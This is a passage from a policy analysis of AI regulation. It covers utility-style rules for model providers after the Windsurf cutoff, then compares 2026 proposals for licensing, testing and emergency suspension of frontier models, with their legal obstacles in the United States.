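Ramzanali and Rajan reconstruct that episode in detail. Windsurf made an AI coding tool, and by April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending access to some Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool to promote. Some of Windsurf's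 frustrated users left for competitors. OpenAI's purchase never closed. Google then paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff, and another coding company bought the rest.

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a law to prevent this. It would forbid a model provider to discriminate unreasonably between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The provider's own applications would count as customers, as would those of companies it has invested in, so Anthropic would have to serve Windsurf on the same terms as Claude Code. Providers could still charge more for faster or better service. They couldn't charge customers for switching to another model, use an application's confidential business information to compete with it, or give their affiliates priority access to scarce computing power. They would also have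 to publish all their prices, discounts and policies on refusing service.

Ramzanali and Rajan think this law would have kept Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off. They are probably right, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its chief rival is not "similarly situated" to one that will stay a customer, and a court would have had to decide. By late 2025, Windsurf offered more than 20 models, with a default based on Claude, so the cutoff hurt it for a few months but did not exclude it permanently.

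The draft covers anyone who offers a foundation model, however small. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes requiring equal service quality, disclosure of how requests are routed and nondiscriminatory terms, but only where evidence shows that a company acts as a gatekeeper. This threshold fits the purpose of utility law better, since customers of a small lab with many rivals can switch. However, the regulator has to prove gatekeeper status before it can help anyone, and a startup may fail before then.

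A neutrality requirement can also conflict with safety precautions. The draft lets a provider refuse sanctioned firms and companies controlled by a foreign adversary, and act against fraud, crime and security incidents. But a lab may want to offer a hazardous capability only to a few vetted customers, and most of those it refused would have done nothing wrong. A neutrality law would need a clear exception to allow this.

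Regulated companies traditionally had to file and publish their charges, called tariffs, and stick to them. Otherwise, a company could obey an equal-access rule and still shut out a rival by setting a price the rival couldn't pay. In a market with few sellers, however, publishing every discount can make it easier for sellers to keep prices high. Three companies take 88 percent of foundation-model revenue, according to figures in *After the AI Crash*, and each would see at once when another cut its price for a big customer. The owners of Chicago's grain elevators published their charges and still fixed them together.

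Narechania and Sitaraman regard nondiscrimination as second best to separation because it is harder to enforce. A regulator has to audit how a company treats its customers or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. The conflict of interest gets worse as model makers build, buy and invest in more applications, which is the main concern of *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). *After the AI Crash* concludes that the Federal Trade Commission lacks the powers and the money for this kind of oversight and calls for a new digital regulator, a proposal Ramzanali and Lenhart repeated in December.

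### Making it easier to switch

Interoperability rules require a company's systems to work with its rivals' systems. Telephone companies had to connect calls to one another's customers, and later had to let people keep their numbers when they switched companies. Both rules made it easier for new companies to win customers.

The best candidate in AI is the chip layer. Nvidia's chips are dominant, and programmers write for them with Nvidia's own software, CUDA. *After the AI Crash* would require such software platforms to interoperate, which would presumably let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on others. Narechania and Sitaraman also want customers to be able to move between clouds, since a developer may want to train a model on one company's computers and run it on another's.

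One proposal would require AI companies to use a common API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to their models. A developer could then replace an OpenAI model with a Google one without rewriting much code. The rule would be cheap, but it may not change much, because applications like Windsurf already let users choose from many models.

A more ambitious idea is to make competitors train a shared model through federated learning, in which each company keeps its own data and contributes only what the model learns from it. Narechania and Sitaraman proposed this in 2024 to stop the company with the most users from gaining a data advantage. Of their proposals for models, this one has held up worst, because user data now matters less to progress than they expected. A shared model would also reduce the variety that makes competition among labs worth its drawbacks.

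### Setting the price

Rate regulation limits what a company may charge. Under the traditional American method, rate-of-return regulation, a commission adds up what the service costs and lets the company collect that much:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × capital base

The capital base is the money that investors have put into plant and equipment and that customers haven't yet paid back. Depreciation is the part that customers pay back this year. The allowed return compensates lenders and shareholders for the use of their money.

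A hypothetical lab spends $20 billion a year on operating costs such as salaries and electricity. It has $100 billion invested in chips, buildings and trained models, which it writes off evenly over four years, and the commission allows a 10 percent return on that investment. In the first year, customers owe $55 billion: $20 billion for operating costs, $25 billion for depreciation and $10 billion for the return. If the lab sells 5 quadrillion tokens that year, the price is $11 per million.

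Nearly half of that price is depreciation, so the price depends heavily on how long the investment lasts. A power line may stay in service for 40 years, while a frontier model may be out of date in one or two.

| Case | Operating costs | Depreciation | Return | Allowed revenue | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-off over 4 years | $20 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | $55 billion | $11.00 |
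| Write-off over 40 years, like a power line | $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $32.5 billion | $6.50 |
| Write-off over 2 years | $20 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion | $16.00 |
| Obsolete after 2 years; customers pay for old and new | $20 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion | $85 billion | $17.00 |
| Obsolete after 2 years; customers pay only for new | $20 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | $55 billion | $11.00 |

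In the last two rows, the commission planned for the chips and models to last four years, but they are obsolete after two, when customers have repaid only half the investment. The lab then spends another $100 billion on replacements. If the old investment stays in the capital base, customers pay for two generations at once. If the commission removes it, the price stays at $11 but investors lose $50 billion, far more than the $17.5 billion return they have received by then. Boston Edison faced the same kind of risk with its cancelled nuclear plant.

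Investors would anticipate this risk. If they thought there was an even chance of such a loss, they would need an allowed return of about 21 percent to expect 10 percent, and that alone would raise the first-year price to about $13.30. Electricity commissions already face a version of this problem because of AI, although the equipment they regulate will still work in 20 years. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes how routine rate cases have become disputes over who pays for grid investments and who bears the risk if the forecasts behind them prove wrong.

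The formula works even less well under competition. If nothing goes obsolete early, the regulated price falls slowly as customers pay down the capital, from $11 to $10.50 in the second year and $9.50 in the fourth. But the OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices has been falling by roughly half each year. At that rate, a rival could sell tokens of the original quality for $5.50 in the second year and less than $1.40 in the fourth. The regulated lab's customers would leave, and the lab could recover its costs only if the government kept cheaper rivals out. Electric companies got that protection as part of the utility bargain. In AI, it would mean shutting out cheaper followers, including free open-weight models, to protect one lab's investors.

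The commission would also have trouble deciding what to price. Kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, but a token from a lab's best model is worth more than one from its smallest. The commission would have to divide the cost of shared research and training among all the lab's models, and there is no correct way to do that.

These difficulties may explain why few people ask for rate regulation of models. Narechania and Sitaraman say it sometimes accompanies equal-access rules. *After the AI Crash* lists it among the traditional tools but recommends only nondiscrimination and interoperability for models. The Jacobin essay does call for "reasonable rates", in a line that Ramzanali and Rajan quote. The formula would work better for cloud computing, where buildings and power connections last longer, though the chips inside them age about as fast as a lab's.

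### Why the formula rewards spending

In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that rate-of-return regulation gives a company a reason to use too much capital. Operating costs pass straight through to customers and earn the company nothing. Capital earns the allowed return, and if that is higher than what the company pays to raise money, the difference is profit. With an allowed return s, a cost of capital r and a capital base K, the extra profit is

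(s − r) × K

As long as s is greater than r, the company gains by making K larger.

Suppose the lab can raise money at 8 percent and is allowed to earn 10 percent on what it invests. It needs more capacity, and can buy $10 billion of chips or pay engineers $1 billion a year to make its models run more efficiently. The chips would cost customers $3.5 billion in the first year ($2.5 billion of depreciation and $1 billion of return), and the engineers would cost them $1 billion. But the chips would bring shareholders $200 million of extra profit and the engineers would bring none, so the lab buys the chips. The formula doesn't reward the kind of efficiency work that let DeepSeek train its V3 model cheaply. It is also a problem for anyone who fears a race to build dangerous models, because it pays labs to accumulate computing power.

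A commission can stop a company from charging customers for wasteful investments, but first it has to recognize them. Regulators could judge when a prudent company would have abandoned a half-built reactor, but it is harder to judge whether a $5 billion training run was prudent when leading researchers disagree about which methods will work.

The incentive to overbuild also depends on what counts as capital. A lab that owns its data centers has a large capital base, while a lab that rents computers has mostly operating costs. A regulated lab would therefore prefer to own its data centers, which *After the AI Crash* proposes to forbid. If a government adopted that ban and also regulated labs' rates, the incentive to overbuild would move to the cloud companies, provided it regulated their rates too.

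Price caps reverse the incentive. The regulator fixes a maximum price for several years and adjusts it by a formula that Britain made famous when it privatized British Telecom in 1984:

new cap = old cap × (1 + inflation − X)

X is the yearly fall in costs, after inflation, that the regulator expects. The company keeps whatever it saves beyond that until the next review, so it has as much reason to economize on chips as on anything else. Under a cap, the lab would hire the engineers and keep the $2.3 billion difference between their pay and the first-year cost of the chips, assuming it would finance the chips at 8 percent.

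For AI, though, X would be very hard to choose. In a slow-moving industry, if a regulator expects costs to fall by 3 percent a year and they fall by 5 percent, the cap after three years is about 6 percent above cost, leaving inflation aside. If a lab's cost per token falls by half each year and the regulator expects 30 percent, the cap after three years is 2.7 times the cost. If the regulator expects 60 percent, the cap is about half the cost and the lab goes bankrupt. More frequent reviews would limit the error, but they would also take away the savings the company was supposed to keep.

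A price cap also gives a company a reason to cut quality. A lab could answer some queries with a smaller model, or let the model reason for less time, and customers would find it hard to prove. The regulator would have to set and enforce quality standards for a product that changes every few months.

### A public option

With a public option, the government supplies the service itself and places no duties on private companies. Private suppliers have to match its price and quality or lose customers. Competition can improve the public supplier too. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a study of Minneapolis, where the city's own waste collectors became more productive after private ones started working alongside them.

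In AI, they would start with computing power. A government cloud could serve researchers and small companies that now rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Japan was already building a supercomputer for this purpose when they wrote. They worry that the proposed American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, might just buy computing time on the big companies' clouds and so send public money to those companies. They also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own as a cooperative. *After the AI Crash* proposes turning data centers that fail in a crash into a public cloud.

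*Public Options* (Sitaraman) compares public AI programs in nine countries and finds trade-offs that include dependence on private companies. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman, 2024) argues that public options and utility rules would together protect innovation and prevent conflicts of interest in a technology the state relies on.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run competitor would achieve much. Private investors already invest heavily in AI, and Meta has reportedly offered engineers $100 million to leave rival labs. A government lab would have to match such offers, and its spending might merely displace private spending. They would support a state lab only if it pursued a specific goal that the market neglects.

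Their objection is convincing against a public frontier lab, but a public cloud that runs existing open-weight models would not have to outcompete others for talent. It would still need chips, and while chips are scarce, each one the government buys is unavailable to someone else. The benefit would then come from changing who gets to use the computers, and perhaps from what regulators could learn from the public cloud's accounts about the true cost of running a model.

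### Would utility rules stifle innovation?

Goldstein and Salib object mainly to managed monopoly, in which the government accepts a single supplier and controls its price and quality. They think this would be a disaster even if AI proved to be a natural monopoly. The government would have to set quality standards for the monopolist, or invite companies to bid for the right to build what it had specified. Either way, officials would be choosing among research methods that experts disagree about.

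Goldstein and Salib also draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize. According to that work, innovation is fastest in a middle range, where companies face enough competition to keep innovating but have enough market power to profit from what they invent. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near that range. The leaders earn high profits from their research, but followers soon compete those profits away, so the leaders have to innovate again. If AI is near that range, the best policy is to do nothing for now.

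Narechania and Sitaraman's article anticipated most of this essay's arguments two years earlier. They answer the advice to wait by citing the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that regulators know too little about a technology when it is young and have too little power over it once it is established. They argue that AI products change fast, but that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate.

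This has held for chips and cloud computing, where the same few companies still lead, but not for models. OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent two years later, when Anthropic had 40 percent, according to figures that Ramzanali and Rajan take from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. A regulator who had designed rules around OpenAI's dominance in 2023 would have targeted the wrong company. Regulation also often remains after a natural monopoly disappears, according to an economics textbook that Goldstein and Salib quote on the railroads, whose cost advantages shrank once trucks arrived in the 1920s.

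One alternative is to leave abuses to antitrust law, but Narechania and Sitaraman make the stronger case against relying on it. Courts have made such cases very hard to win. A company that accuses a rival of pricing below cost to drive it out must show that the rival could later recoup its losses. In 2009 internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court ruled against them on the ground that AT&T had no duty to sell to them. Windsurf would have faced the same obstacle. The Court has also never adopted the doctrine that a monopolist must share an essential facility. Even a winning case takes years and binds only one company, and firms that depend on one another's models and computers are reluctant to sue.

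Goldstein and Salib rely on cheap followers to restrain the leaders, and many of those followers publish open-weight models. Narechania and Sitaraman expected less from openness. Some "open" licenses forbid uses that would threaten the model's owner. Anyone who runs an open model still needs chips and cloud computing from the same few companies, which can promote their own products instead. Amazon, for instance, launched a database service in 2019 based on MongoDB, an open-source database. Openness can also help a dominant firm, as Android has helped Google.

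They also predicted that open models might quickly fall behind, which was too pessimistic. Their comparison with Linux, which never displaced Windows on desktop computers, is selective, because Linux runs most of the world's servers. An open model can hold down prices without a large market share, as long as customers could plausibly switch to it. Their point about chips and cloud computing still holds, but it supports regulating those layers and gives little support for regulating models.

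Goldstein and Salib want to protect the labs' incentive to build better models, while Narechania and Sitaraman worry about the companies that build on top of those models. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research on "kill zones", areas near a dominant platform where investors won't fund startups because the platform would crush them. They also credit separation and nondiscrimination rules for telephone and internet lines with much of the early growth of online services. Those lines changed slowly, so the example shows that utility rules can help the customers of a stable network, but it is weaker evidence that the rules would not harm innovation in the network itself.

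The temporary market power that Goldstein and Salib welcome is what Ramzanali and Rajan call "serial monopoly", in which one company after another dominates for a few months. During those months, a leader can charge high prices, which pay for research and last only until followers catch up. It can also cut off a startup, which may fail before the next leader arrives. Rate regulation would take away the high prices that reward innovation, while a neutrality rule would stop only the exclusion. Goldstein and Salib accept as much when they write that tools meant to increase competition are consistent with their analysis. Their objection therefore defeats price controls on models, but not most of what the Vanderbilt writers propose.

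A neutrality rule for models would still have drawbacks, mainly lawsuits over which customers are similarly situated. The evidence for it is also thin, consisting of the Windsurf case and a January 2026 dispute in which Anthropic reportedly curtailed xAI's use of its models through the coding tool Cursor. A lighter rule could prevent most of the harm by requiring the largest providers to publish their terms and give, say, 90 days' notice before ending a customer's access. Under that rule, Windsurf would have had 90 days instead of five to move its users to another model, and Anthropic could still have declined to supply OpenAI.

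## How would a license to build or release frontier models work?

Under a licensing system, a lab would have to convince the government that a model was safe enough before releasing it. Neutrality rules, price caps and even forced breakups would not require this, so a lab could still release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the proposals put to Congress in 2026 are weaker than licensing because they would let a lab release a model unless the government finds it dangerous.

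In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above some level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities then spread. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with licenses as one way to enforce the standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework with licenses for advanced models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) then set out the choices such a system would involve.

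### Which models need a license

Suppose a lab wants to train a general-purpose model over 100 days. Training will take 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Over the past three years, the lab has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on developing AI.

Most proposals would decide whether to cover a lab by counting the computing operations it uses to train a model. The count is a rough guide to danger, but the lab can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's plan, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the same threshold, but only for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

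The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and adds duties as companies get bigger. Any developer over the threshold must publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed outside verifier to assess it continuously. The hypothetical lab would be in this top group.

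A fixed compute threshold covers less and less as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A lab could then build an equally dangerous model that the bill doesn't cover. Officials would need to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets them raise it.

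ControlAI would avoid this problem by prohibiting some capabilities at any scale. One prohibition covers AI systems that improve other AI systems, which would outlaw much of the AI-assisted research METR found at Anthropic. A regulator would also have trouble finding the prohibited capabilities in models it doesn't license.

### Applying for permission

Smith describes three points at which a government could require a license: when a company sets up a large data center, when a lab trains a model there, and when the lab releases it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would get a license for its data center, and OpenAI would get one to train a model and another to release it. A government could instead issue a single license for the whole process, or require only a release license and refuse it to labs that trained their models carelessly. But a foreign government could steal a model from a badly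 guarded data center before the lab applied to release it, so Smith wants requirements at all three points.

ControlAI also proposes three licenses, but its third is for businesses that build applications on a model, which would have to declare what they used the model for and in which sector. Data centers that could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a license, and would have to track their chips and check their customers' identities. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach that speed. Such a data center would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, and the hypothetical lab needs a data center about 350 times as powerful. The rule would cover many companies and universities that could not train a frontier model on their own machines.

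Before training, the lab's application can describe only its plans. Under ControlAI's system, the lab would explain how it intended to limit the risks and how it would shut the model down if those risks became unacceptable. Smith would add security checks and tests at regular intervals during training, so the lab would find out early if the model was becoming dangerous.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing at the Commerce Department. This requirement resembles a license, but the filing contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a lab they consider unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 0.2% of earnings for a lab earning $2 billion a year.

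### Showing that the model is safe enough

Once the lab has trained the model, evaluators can measure its capabilities and red-team it, which means trying to make it behave dangerously. The regulator then needs a standard for judging the results.

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths, or an expected loss of $10 billion at $10 million per life, roughly the value US agencies use. The model would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than that, which a lab could easily argue for a product used across the economy. The bill doesn't require this arithmetic, but its definition seems to allow it.

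In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants them to meet "high standards of safety". A regulator who took the comparison seriously would be unlikely to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, whatever the benefits.

Both approaches depend on measurements, some of which don't exist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The blueprint relies on both. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the burden of proof determines whether the lab can release it. The lab can't release the model if it has to prove safety, but it can if the government has to prove danger.

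Designers also disagree about who should do the testing. Government testers don't depend on the labs for income, but there are too few of them. Private testers may go easy on the labs that hire them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would start with government examiners and bring in accredited private firms only once there were enough of them. Labs would pay those firms through a fund run by the regulator, and no firm could get more than a set share of its revenue from one lab.

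The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers from the start. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but the bill would also protect them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove willful misconduct. ARI opposes such immunity wherever public safety depends on a private firm's examination.

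### Monitoring and updates

A license can require the lab to keep watching its model after release. Smith suggests monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, because testers will probably miss some dangers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. The lab then has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier has 7 more to judge them. The lab must also report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. The bill fines a lab that hires no verifier, withholds documents or fails to file its responses, but it sets no penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. The Commerce Department might close this gap, because the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

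Updates are awkward to license because developers adjust their models almost every week, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. If every update needed a 30-day review, about four would always be waiting, and urgent security fixes would be delayed too. ControlAI proposes automatically approving submissions that closely resemble an existing license and add no significant capability. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report for substantial changes, such as letting customers retrain the model or releasing its weights. A report seems too weak a safeguard for an open-weight release, since no later order can recall the copies.

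### Suspension and appeal

Suppose that three months after release, the verifier finds that the model gives useful help in making a deadly virus. The regulator in a licensing system could suspend the license until the lab fixed the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer an "imminent catastrophic risk" to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the lab to stop releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further. The order would go through these steps:

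1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the lab receives it. The lab gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.
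4. Once there is a final order, the lab can challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and someone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The Secretary's power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Because a risk can be present before a disaster is approaching, a bold Secretary might use the power against any model capable of contributing to such an incident, while a cautious one might wait for signs that somebody was planning an attack.

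Anthropic has since pitched a draft bill to Congress that would let the government block a model only if it imminently threatened harm above the same two thresholds, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The draft seems narrower than Anthropic's request in June that the government have power over models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

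ARI would bring in judges much sooner. Its emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A wrongly accused lab could resume work within days. But the government would have only three days to prepare a case about a technology that few judges understand.

### What the 2026 proposals amount to

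The most extreme of the year's proposals, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The table compares it with the other four.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | Sanction | Type of rule |
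|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, June | 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The government, after outside testing | No unacceptable risk from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research | Blocked or reversed release; fines tied to global revenue | Required test with a government veto |
| OpenAI, June | Frontier developers, with no exact line | The lab, after a government test | "Severe risk", undefined | Liability for severe harm; no power to block | Required test and audit |
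| FRONTIER Act, July | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Private verifiers; the Secretary of Commerce in emergencies | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for orders, no imminent catastrophic risk | Fines of up to $1 million a day for most violations; emergency suspension | Registration, disclosure and audit, with an emergency brake |
| ARI, August | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs | Government examiners; courts for longer orders | Federal minimum standards that regulators can't weaken | Penalties; temporary halts and recalls | Binding standards and supervision, with an emergency brake |
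| Sanders and Casar, September | Superintelligence | Congress, with a new department to enforce the law | None that a developer could meet | Permanent prohibition | Ban |

Unlike the plans from Smith and ControlAI, none of these is a license in the strict sense. Amodei's proposal comes closest. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. But his measures only require a test and let the government block a model that does badly, without making the lab wait for approval.

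The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, still called the plan a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

OpenAI's blueprint is further from a license. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but couldn't stop the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway. Khan notes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with the labs. Three years earlier, Altman had asked for an agency that could take a lab's license away.

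The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers but not the labs. ARI's blueprint is stricter because the government would set the safety standards, while OpenAI's plan would let the labs largely write their own. ARI would also make a lab stop further development or deployment during a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, which would put the burden of proof on the lab, as a license would. The Sanders-Casar ban has the same effect as requiring a license and granting none.

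OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on frontier safety, such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. Khan warns that if Congress does this before CAISI has working test methods, there will be a period with no effective rules. The FRONTIER Act seems to have this problem. It would bar states from enforcing new obligations on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports, apparently from the day it became law. But labs would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the biggest wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the first verifier was licensed. ARI avoids the gap by letting federal compliance replace a state duty only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

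Congress may choose a different mix. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe ones, subject to challenge in federal court (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They hadn't settled who would test the models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled at the end of November. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

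### Regulating the company instead of the model

Apart from the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, counting operations has a deeper problem, which is that it ties regulation to individual models rather than to the companies that develop them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers as companies, whatever the size of any single model. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

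Their main evidence comes from September 2024, when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. At about that time, OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it uses more computing power to answer a question. Its capabilities came partly from computing power used when customers ran it, which the bill wouldn't have counted. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

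It is also unclear what to count toward the threshold. A lab may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a run that failed halfway, or release a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Regulators would need a rule for each case, and labs could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its emergency orders also cover later models that a developer trains largely on a suspended model's outputs.

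Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate whole companies, using a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. When they wrote, this would have covered perhaps five to ten American firms. Rules for a whole company can cover risks that don't belong to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system or leaks a secret training method. US law regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change too fast for regulators to approve one by one. This approach could include a license, which the government would grant to the lab rather than to each model.

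A spending trigger could also miss dangerous models. If DeepSeek could train V3 for about $5 million, a small company may one day build one without spending enough to come under the law. Company size is only a proxy for danger, so the trigger could also cover harmless models with large budgets.

The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties, Anthropic's framework and ARI's blueprint all apply only to developers that exceed both a computing threshold and a financial one. This exempts rich labs whose models are efficient enough to stay under the computing threshold, and small labs with huge models. Covering developers that exceed either threshold would close both gaps, but would also regulate many more companies.

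### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball has also proposed a voluntary system in which the government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. A certified lab would get protection from tort suits seeking compensation for harm caused by customers misusing its model. The private bodies would compete on cost and method, and the government could withdraw their authorization. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough to AI. The private bodies could also help labs share safety information without breaking antitrust law.

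A lab would join if the protection was worth more to it than the cost of certification. Suppose a large lab faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $20 billion misuse case. Protection is then worth $200 million a year, so the lab would pay $50 million for certification. A startup with $100 million in assets faces the same chance of the same verdict, but it can't lose more than it owns. Protection is worth only $1 million a year to the startup, so it stays out. The scheme therefore attracts companies with a lot to lose and does little about a small, reckless developer with a dangerous model.

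A lab that lost its certificate would lose its protection but could still sell its model, so certification can't replace a power to stop a release. Certification also leaves some victims without compensation and gives a certified lab less reason to do more than the standard requires. ARI opposes giving labs any immunity for passing an examination. Certification could still be useful alongside an emergency power to block releases, especially for harms too small or too familiar to justify blocking a model.

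### Legal obstacles in the United States

Free-speech law is the least predictable obstacle to licensing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Another appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that the government can still regulate what code does. Model weights are harder to classify because they are billions of numbers that no person reads for their meaning. A developer that publishes its weights would probably have a stronger free-speech claim than a company that sells answers through a website. A license for data centers should be the easiest to defend because it regulates machines and doesn't restrict what anyone may publish.

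If courts do treat releasing a model as speech, a license would be a prior restraint, which they rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to act quickly, go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof there. ARI's 72-hour orders fit that pattern fairly well. The FRONTIER Act fits it badly, because a provisional order can last 45 days before a court can review it, and the lab has to bring the case. (The bill does allow earlier challenges to the law's own constitutionality.)

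Even disclosure rules carry some legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content.

Congress can delegate the detailed licensing rules to an agency if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only in 1935, and it kept this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A law requiring an agency to weigh a model's benefits against defined catastrophic risks would very likely meet that test.

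Giving power to private bodies is legally riskier. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. The 2025 decision allowed a private body to help run a federal program because the agency stayed in charge. The use of private verifiers is therefore less likely to be struck down if they only advise, as they mostly do under the FRONTIER Act, and the government makes the binding decisions.

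A president can't have an agency create a license without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. The power to license frontier models would surely qualify. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defense, to make developers report on their models, but it didn't require them to get permission to build or release them.

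Without a new statute, officials who want to stop a release have to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, as the Trump administration did in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would restrict that practice by making emergency orders issued under the act the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

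## How did the US government come to control model releases without a licensing law?

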